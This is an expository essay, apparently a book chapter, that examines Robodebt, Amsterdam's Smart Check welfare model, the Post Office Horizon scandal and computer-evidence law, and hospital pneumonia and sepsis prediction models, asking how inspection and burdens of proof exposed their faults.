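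Kyrou counted 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which first-tier members questioned the legal basis of averaging, and about 114 in which they accepted averaging. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives a minister's slightly lower figure of 424 decisions against averaging.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the clearest of these decisions on 8 March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission left two of his questions unanswered and didn't consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and set aside the department's decision.

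The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal. Its litigation duties required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it didn't, and it kept averaging other people's income. It justified continuing by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. In May 2018 the department received internal advice not to appeal another loss, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the lack of appeals "shielded" the government from bad publicity.

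When tribunal decisions are not published, a successful appeal corrects one case but leaves the rule in place. Each new appellant had to discover the same flaw and explain it to a tribunal member who might never have heard of Carney's reasoning. Most people never reached the tribunal. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 1,000 people the scheme affected, and some came after it had ended.

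The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of reviews at about 220,000 before 2017 and about 929,000 from early 2017 onwards. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews therefore date from the period when Carney ruled or later, which shows the consequences of ignoring the early decisions. The inquiry described a systemic failure on which "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression".

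The national manager of appeals hadn't read Carney's decision. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she says that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, and only a small share of them concerned averaging. Someone in the department had also summarised Carney's decision for its chief lawyer by May 2017, so failing to read decisions was not the only problem.

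Publishing the decisions might not have been enough either. Newspapers were criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks attacked its legal basis at a conference while a government lawyer emailed summaries back to the department, and in April 2018 Carney published an article that questioned the debts' legal basis. The government continued the scheme anyway. A run of published rulings would have been harder to dismiss than a conference paper, and other recipients could have cited them. But the rulings would not have bound the department in the next case, so it could have kept losing publicly and still continued the scheme.

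### How the scheme ended

Two recipients took the question to the Federal Court, whose rulings the government could not ignore. Ms Masterton sued on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. The inquiry concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging and took similar steps when Deanna Amato sued in June.

On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion against averaging. The responsible minister first saw it five weeks later, and announced on 19 November that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The announcement came almost five years after the first legal advice on the practice, and two years and eight months after Carney's decision. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful soon afterwards, and the government closed it on 30 June 2020.

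Counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. The New Daily reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* says it affected more than 440,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Several people killed themselves while the government was pursuing them.

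In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelling or refunding A$1.76 billion in debts and paying A$112 million in compensation. The claimants reopened the case after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. With legal and administrative costs, the second settlement could cost A$548 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Ministers had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. The inquiry estimated that it saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, excluding the second settlement.

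The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel witnesses and documents, made 57 recommendations, several of which deal with inspection. It recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier welfare decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It also asked the government to consider introducing a law on automated decisions, under which independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms, and setting up a body to audit such systems.

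The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The remaining one, which has no number, would stop documents being kept confidential merely because they are Cabinet documents. This confidentiality covers documents like the 2015 proposal that left out averaging.

Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal's president must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing, and must tell ministers about systemic problems it notices. A senior panel can also take a case that raises a wider issue, and most tribunal members have to consider its ruling in similar cases. Kyrou thinks these powers would have forced a decision on robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering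 to settle. A settlement would have left the rule in place again, unless the president had found another case or alerted the minister.

Holding individuals responsible has taken even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which reported in March 2026 on whether their conduct in 2015, 2017 and 2018 was seriously corrupt. The Independent Australia opinion piece *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* says the report all but exonerated a former minister and a former department head. It also objects that the anti-corruption commission heard witnesses in private.

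### A model built to be inspected

The Netherlands had its own welfare scandal, in which biased algorithms led officials to treat innocent people as fraudsters. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city set out to build a fair machine-learning model, without secrecy or bias against vulnerable groups.

Amsterdam's Smart Check model sorted new applications for social assistance into "research-worthy" and "not research-worthy", and an employee then checked the label. The city disclosed in its public register of algorithms that the model had learned from historical data and used 15 data points about each application. These included whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, the total value of their assets, and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The developers left out sex, nationality and age,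 as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity.

The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. An official could therefore see, for instance, how much an applicant's four old addresses had added to her score.

Outsiders could examine the Amsterdam model too. The Pulitzer Center reports that, after a public records request, the city gave journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw studied this material together and published their findings in 2025, in articles including *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

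### Bias before and after the correction

To find out whether the model treated some groups worse, the city had to compare how often the model flagged honest applicants of each sex and nationality. Reading the model could not show this, and the same is true of any rule. The city therefore needed applicants' sex and nationality in its test data, even though the model did not use them.

The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means letting some past cases count for less than others. Suppose that investigators had looked into 100 foreign applicants and found errors in 50, and had looked into 300 Dutch applicants and found errors in 90. The rates are 50% and 30%, perhaps because investigators searched the foreign applicants' files harder. If each of the 50 foreign errors counts as only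 three-sevenths of a case, they add up to about 21.4, and the foreign rate becomes

21.4 ÷ (21.4 + 50) = 30%.

A model trained on these weighted cases is less likely to associate error with features common among foreign applicants, such as having many addresses.

After the correction, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and foreign applicants at about the same rate on the city's test data. But when the city tried it on live applications from April to July 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. According to a summary of the investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, the bias that remained in the pilot, including against women, ultimately led the city to scrap the system. The city also found that the model wasn't effective, and it ended the project within months of the pilot.

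It's hard to say exactly why the bias shifted. Weights that balance past cases may not balance new ones if different people apply, and balancing the model by nationality can disturb its balance by sex. A pilot of a few months also produces a limited number of wrong flags in each group, so chance may explain part of the difference. A larger pilot could have reduced that uncertainty, but more people would have faced needless investigations.

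### Would openness help cheats?

Few welfare offices reveal as much as Amsterdam did. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) reports that Rotterdam officials accidentally gave journalists key information about their fraud model. The journalists found that the model discriminated by ethnicity.

Officials who defend secrecy in fraud detection usually argue that people would game a published rule. If a city announced that it never investigated applicants with savings under €3,000, some people with €10,000 would declare €2,900. To make up for the cases it missed, the city would have to investigate more honest applicants. Disclosing only individual scores could also be risky, because someone who collected enough of them might work out the rule.

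The risk seems small for the inputs that Amsterdam used. An applicant can't change whether she has had benefits before, and the city can look it up. The city also has her past addresses. She could avoid adding another by not registering her next move, but only if she planned her fraud that far ahead. Assets are easier to misreport, since an applicant may declare them herself. But Dutch social assistance has a limit on assets, so a dishonest applicant has a reason to hide her savings whether or not she knows about the model.

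A cheat would learn more from finer details, such as the points for each level of assets and the score at which the city opens an investigation. With both, she could calculate how much to hide. The city could reasonably withhold those numbers from the public and show them to an auditor or a court. It could also investigate a few applications at random, so that no set of answers would guarantee avoiding an investigation. Random checks would also show how many errors the model misses, which the city can't learn by investigating only the people it flags.

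The risk of cheating doesn't justify withholding bias tests, because knowing that a model wrongly flags too many women doesn't help anyone cheat. Yet these tests are often kept secret too. In Denmark, according to GIJN, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when researchers asked about its contracts for fraud-control algorithms, and disclosed nothing about any human rights checks it had made beforehand.

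Publishing Robodebt's method would have carried even less risk. People who knew it averaged income could have worked out which payslips to look for, and those who owed nothing had the most to gain.

### What inspection achieved in Amsterdam

Inspection revealed faults in Smart Check, including one that had not shown up in earlier tests. The developers could see every contribution to every score but still couldn't make the model fair to all the groups they tested. One model in one city doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible, but this case is evidence against the assumption that faults are easy to repair once people can see them.

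Openness was also not the only reason Amsterdam's pilot ended quickly. Australian officials knew in 2014 that averaging gave wrong amounts, and went ahead because ministers wanted savings. Amsterdam had announced a trial and said it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for its citizens, so stopping was one of the expected outcomes. England's exam regulator had published its formula too, and backed down only when students saw their grades. Journalists inspected Amsterdam's system about two years after the pilot, so their work played no part in the decision to stop. The city stopped because it measured the results by group and was prepared to act on them.

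Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if it had passed every test. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the project itself because its members thought the city was treating people who asked for help as suspects, and that a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would not change that. The developers could respond to complaints about bias by adjusting the weights, but only the city's politicians could decide whether to look for fraud this way at all.

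## The Post Office's accounting system and the presumption that computers work

Australian tribunal members could reject a robodebt because they could see that it rested on averaged income. English criminal courts could not see how Horizon produced the figures that the Post Office used to prosecute people who ran its branches. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but the case matters for AI because prosecutors asked courts to trust a machine's output, and the rules of evidence required the accused to show that the machine had gone wrong.

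### How a branch came up short

The technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran Horizon, which the Post Office began installing in 1999. Sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often ran a post office counter inside their own shop, used it for every sale and payment. At the end of each accounting period Horizon calculated

expected cash = opening cash + money taken in − money paid out,

and the sub-postmaster counted what she actually had. If she had less, the difference was a shortfall. Perhaps someone had stolen the money, a clerk had mistyped an amount, or Horizon had recorded a transaction wrongly. The number on the screen looked the same in each case.

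In 2015, for example, a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller one. The screen didn't change when she confirmed the delivery, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the smaller branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Anyone who compared the two branches' records could see that only £8,000 had left the main branch. Other bugs left no such evidence, including one that made entries from 2010 reappear in later accounts at 14 branches, although nobody there had typed them in again.

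The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they repay any shortfall. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000, and when she followed the instructions, the shortfall doubled. She later signed accounts that she knew didn't match her cash, because otherwise she couldn't have kept trading. The Post Office charged her with theft, though its investigator had found no evidence of it. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting, and her plea then seemed to confirm that the computer had been right.

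### Who held the logs

Fujitsu stored a log of what each branch had entered into Horizon, and its engineers kept separate files on known errors and on the faults that branches reported. A sub-postmaster could see only her own transactions, going back a couple of months at most. She couldn't look up whether another branch had reported the same problem, and many sub-postmasters remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for a branch's full log, but it had to pay for requests beyond a yearly allowance, and it didn't always ask for the log before prosecuting. A company that supplies a machine often controls the evidence about the machine's failures, as carmakers do with crash data.

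Most of the accused couldn't have worked out what had happened from the full log alone. A log that lists £8,000 four times could mean four deliveries or one delivery and a bug. They would have needed the error files to learn of the bug, and an engineer to interpret those files. Horizon was therefore opaque to them partly because of secrecy and partly because they lacked the technical skill to read its records, but Fujitsu's staff could follow much of what had happened.

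Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, had a defence expert, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data. A jury convicted her in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. That autumn, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had met to discuss a bug that made the accounts of about 60 branches appear to balance when they didn't. They wrote in a note of the meeting that the bug might affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures, but Misra's lawyers didn't receive the note. The bug, known as the "receipts and payments mismatch", is the first listed in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019).

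### From a statutory test to a presumption

The Post Office didn't have to prove to Misra's jury that Horizon worked, though until 2000 it would have had to make some attempt. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could use a computer's statement as evidence of a fact only if it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault couldn't have affected the statement's contents (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

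The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and an older, judge-made presumption applied from the following year. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) gives its classic wording, that courts "will presume that mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary. The accused must therefore find evidence that the software may have been faulty, even though the system belongs to someone else. If she can, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

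Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had itself argued for the repeal of section 69, because the section made private prosecutions harder. It also reports barrister Paul Marshall's view that the Law Commission made a "colossal" error by assuming that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault. If this were true, the presumption that computers work would be reasonable, because operators could report the errors they saw. But sub-postmasters couldn't see many of Horizon's errors, and the Post Office knew this.

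The presumption also has a statistical flaw. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 branches produce 120,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 accounts, or 60 a year. Most people would call this software reliable, because it is right 99.95% of the time. But if 40 people a year steal from their branches, 60% of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. A court that presumes the computer was right would then be wrong about most of the accounts that lead to a prosecution, even though the software is right about almost all accounts.

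Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised tills because she knew how they normally worked. A Post Office manager might have vouched for Horizon in the same way. But the defence could at least have cross-examined him about what he knew of Horizon's faults, and he would have had to ask Fujitsu to answer honestly.

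### The 2019 judgment

Sub-postmasters got access to the error files only by suing as a group. Computer Weekly had published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and an action group formed the same year. The Post Office hired independent investigators, then dismissed them in 2015. In 2017 the High Court allowed a group action, which 555 people eventually joined. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. During the trial about the software, it asked the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, to step down, but he refused.

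Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on the software, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), on 16 December 2019. Experts for both sides could work through individual bugs because the error files were in evidence. Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He held that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust and that its replacement was at first only slightly better.

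He also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely add or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the older version of the system, a transaction they inserted through the branch's own terminal could look as if the sub-postmaster had entered it. Even a complete log could therefore be misleading about who had made each entry, and a court that relied on one needed to know who else could write to it.

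The claimants had settled days earlier for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it. The judgment mattered more to them than the money, because people with convictions could now cite a court's findings about the software. Other sub-postmasters could use the judge's reasons because they were public, as in the Wisconsin sentencing cases, whereas the tribunal rulings that might have helped robodebt's victims were unpublished. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's.

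In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office, warned it in writing that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The convicted sub-postmasters' lawyers first saw that advice in 2020.

### Quashing the convictions

The Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. Other authorities also prosecuted sub-postmasters, which explains part of the difference.

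Hearing appeals one by one would have taken many more years, so in May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. No court reviewed the individual cases, and the Act may have cleared some people who had stolen money. As with England's exam grades, it was quicker to reverse every decision than to find out which ones were wrong. The Act excluded cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) counts about 100 of those prosecutions, and reviews of them were still unfinished in July 2026.

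People convicted in 2000 waited 24 years for the Act, and compensation has taken longer still. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

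In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that some senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could produce false figures, while the Post Office went on treating Horizon's data as accurate. He left it to a later volume to address how this happened and who was to blame. A police investigation was continuing in June 2026.

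### Changing the English rule

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as evidence from Horizon, automated fraud detection or plagiarism detection. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages or video. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, which is harder to explain because a breathalyser calculates its result.

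The ministry doubts that the presumption caused the scandal. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. It also worries about delay, because computer evidence appears in so many prosecutions.

The ministry is right that Misra's lawyers would have received the note of the meeting if the Post Office had obeyed the disclosure rules. But the presumption affects disclosure too. When a court presumes that a system works, the prosecutor gains nothing by looking for faults, and any fault it finds helps the other side. If the prosecutor has to prove reliability instead, gaps in its knowledge weaken its case. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that evidence to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without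 access to the system.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that every text message was genuine. In the debate, reported in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister on other countries' rules. Germany, for example, requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and Arbuthnot said that criminal justice there still functioned.

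Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that the minister would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules, the courts' rulebook, than pass a law. In September 2026 the ministry's website still showed no response to the evidence it had collected, and the presumption remained in force.

A change to criminal procedure alone would also leave out civil cases. In 2007, Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, lost a civil case in which the Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

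### The proposed American rule

US federal courts have been considering a similar problem. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. A party might avoid this requirement by submitting a program's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts amendments for the federal judiciary, proposed a Rule 707 to prevent this. The draft rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that is offered without an expert and would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

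The committee approved the draft for public comment in May 2025 by eight votes to one, with the Department of Justice opposed. Commenters disagreed about almost everything.

Civil liberties groups and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Thomas Allman, a former company lawyer, told the committee that the problem might not exist, and that he would prefer a separate rule with a presumption against unreliable black-box evidence. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the association's concern about location data and surveillance footage, and a worry that only rich parties could afford the experts.

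Criminal defence lawyers feared the opposite effect. Their national association, NACDL (2026), warned that the rule could become a "pathway for admission" for evidence with no expert to cross-examine. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply seems persuasive if the alternative is no rule, but it doesn't answer those who want to require an expert every time.

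A revised draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) moved closer to the defence lawyers' position. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, and would have to notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, it could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show through validation that the error rate is low.

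Horizon shows a risk in that exception. The hypothetical software above has an error rate of 0.05%, which would impress most judges, yet most of the shortfalls it reports are false. A useful validation study would have to measure errors among disputed shortfalls, which would require the logs.

The revised rule might not cover a system like Horizon, because it applies only to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that adds up a branch's cash arguably does none of these. The committee narrowed the rule in response to the complaint that it was too broad, but courts can also convict people on evidence from ordinary software.

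In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment yet. It held a panel of experts in Boston on 15 October. The speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

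### A tax authority that had to prove its own case

The burden of proof can also fall on the institution that ran the process. Denmark's tax authority sued in London for about £1.4 billion, alleging that traders had tricked it into refunding dividend tax they had never paid. In a claim for deceit, the claimant must show that it relied on the false statements. The High Court dismissed the claim in October 2025 because the authority couldn't show that its largely automated refund process had relied on the alleged misstatements. The ruling concerned reliance, not opacity, so it doesn't support the view that courts should distrust systems nobody can inspect. But unlike the Post Office, the tax authority had to prove what had led it to pay with no presumption to help it. An appeal is due in 2027.

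## Hospital predictions of pneumonia and sepsis

Unlike the Post Office's sub-postmasters, who couldn't see the files that recorded Horizon's errors, patients at many American hospitals can read their doctors' notes. In one large survey, about a fifth of those who did found a mistake. Hospitals also use software to predict which patients will die or become dangerously ill. Researchers have found serious faults in two well-known examples, one by reading the model and the other by counting how often its predictions were wrong.

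### What a clinical note is for

A clinical note usually records the patient's symptoms, the doctor's findings, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The doctor on the next shift uses it to continue the treatment. If the patient gets worse, a hospital reviewer can check whether the findings supported the diagnosis, and a court can do the same if the patient sues. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever and a shadow on an X-ray may be mistaken, but a second doctor can look at the same X-ray and disagree.

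This only works if the note is accurate. Busy doctors paste old passages into new notes and import outdated medication lists, and hospitals have almost no systems for checking the result. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, therefore surveyed patients at three US health systems. In 2017 they invited 136,815 people, and 29,656 responded. Of these, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors.

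Among these readers, 4,830 (21.1%) thought they had found a mistake other than a typing error. Of these, 42.3% called the worst one serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. Of the 356 very serious mistakes that the researchers could classify, about 28% concerned a diagnosis, 24% the patient's medical history, and 14% medicines or allergies. One patient found a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten. Others said their notes described examinations that had never taken place, a kind of mistake that no later reader could have discovered from the note.

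These figures show what patients believed, since nobody checked the notes against the facts. Only 22% of those invited responded, and people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* reports a smaller survey in which 26 of 210 patients reported errors, and says some of these may be disagreements with the doctor.

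Patients probably miss many errors. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 31% of readers who worked in health care had found a mistake, compared with 19% of other readers. People with a master's degree or doctorate found mistakes about twice as often as people whose education ended with high school. The more educated group's notes are unlikely to have contained twice as many mistakes, so a right to read a record probably helps some people much more than others.

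One patient in the survey carried a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of cancer, but found a note that wrongly listed the mutation as absent. The provider corrected the note immediately. But in a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, about 42% of those who had found an error or omission in their records did nothing about it.

### Reading a pneumonia model

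In the mid-1990s a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, a kind of machine learning too complex for anyone to follow. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, the simpler method that Dressel and Farid used to match COMPAS, scored 0.77.

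The project also tested a program that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that followed this rule could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients. But they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive care, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could read, even if those were less accurate.

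In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a method that gives up much less accuracy. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where

- p is the patient's probability of dying,
- log(p ÷ (1 − p)) is the "log odds", a scale on which the model can simply add up contributions,
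- β₀ is the starting score, which corresponds to the average risk,
- x₁ to xₙ are facts about the patient, such as age and temperature,
- each f is a curve that turns one of those facts into a number to add or subtract.

In logistic regression every f has to be a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount, but here each f can be a curve of any shape that fits the data. In the pneumonia model, the risk is flat up to age 50, rises slowly until about 66, climbs steeply until about 90 and then levels off. A doctor can print and inspect each curve.

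The researchers then added a few terms that each depend on two facts at once, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ). One such term combines age and cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The final model had 46 single-fact terms and 10 two-fact terms.

Here is how the model would score an 86-year-old man with asthma and a temperature of 41.6°C, if nothing else about him changed the score. The asthma figure is invented, but the others are close to the model's.

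| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.35 |
| Temperature | +1.0 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.15 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.15), or 24%. A doctor who reads the table will notice the minus sign beside asthma. If she deletes that term, the predicted risk rises to 30%, and if she changes it to +0.3, the risk is 37%. The other terms stay the same, so she knows exactly how her change affects the prediction.

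### Why an accuracy test would have missed the asthma rule

The model's rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die described the data correctly. These patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. The model could not separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of the treatment.

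Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 such patients would die if treated at home, but 60 would die if treated in intensive care. If hospitals send nearly all of them to intensive care, their recorded death rate is about 6%, well below the 11% average for all pneumonia patients. A model that predicts 6% matches the records, but if a hospital uses that prediction to send these patients home, their death rate rises to 15%.

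Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352 from the same dataset. Doctors had given the asthma patients in both groups the same intensive care, so the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia would have improved its test score. Deleting the rule makes the model safer but would probably lower that score. A randomised trial could have exposed the problem, but only by sending some asthma patients home, which would be unethical.

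By reading the model, the researchers also found faults that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients got treatment earlier too. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and the researchers found that the dataset recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

But readers can only catch faults that look wrong to them, so a false pattern that fits what doctors already believe would go unnoticed. The asthma pattern stood out because everyone involved knew that asthma is dangerous. It is harder to judge the same model's small jump in risk at age 67, which could reflect changes after retirement, or another at 86, which could reflect doctors treating very old patients differently or could be an accident of the data.

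A model can also be too large to inspect in full. The same paper describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, and the researchers showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. A hospital could check a single prediction that way, but a bad rule that affects only pregnant women could go unnoticed among the thousands of other terms.

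In the 1990s the researchers noticed the asthma rule before any patient depended on the model, so no patient had to contest a decision. None of the courts, schools or welfare offices that later had to withdraw a system corrected it this early.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two in three cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Hospitals therefore want early warning, and hundreds in the US bought a warning system from Epic, which also sold them their health record software. The system's first version was a regression with fixed weights, which is closer to ordinary statistics than to what most people now call AI. It recalculated each patient's score every few minutes.

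In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their hospital. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
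| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 88% of those alerts would have been false. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested the model without the tuning a hospital should do before using it. Epic said each hospital has to choose its own threshold, because a lower one catches more sepsis and a higher one raises fewer false alarms. This is true, but it doesn't explain the result, because the AUC covers every possible threshold and changing the threshold can't improve it.

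Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and its inputs. If so, hospitals could read the model they were using, so they weren't in Loomis's position. But a model's formula doesn't show how often it will be wrong on a particular hospital's wards, and the weakness came to light only when Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to patients.

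The list of inputs did help explain the failure afterwards. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that one input was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The model could therefore raise a patient's score because her doctor suspected an infection, and such a score would not tell that doctor anything new. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) measured the effect. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

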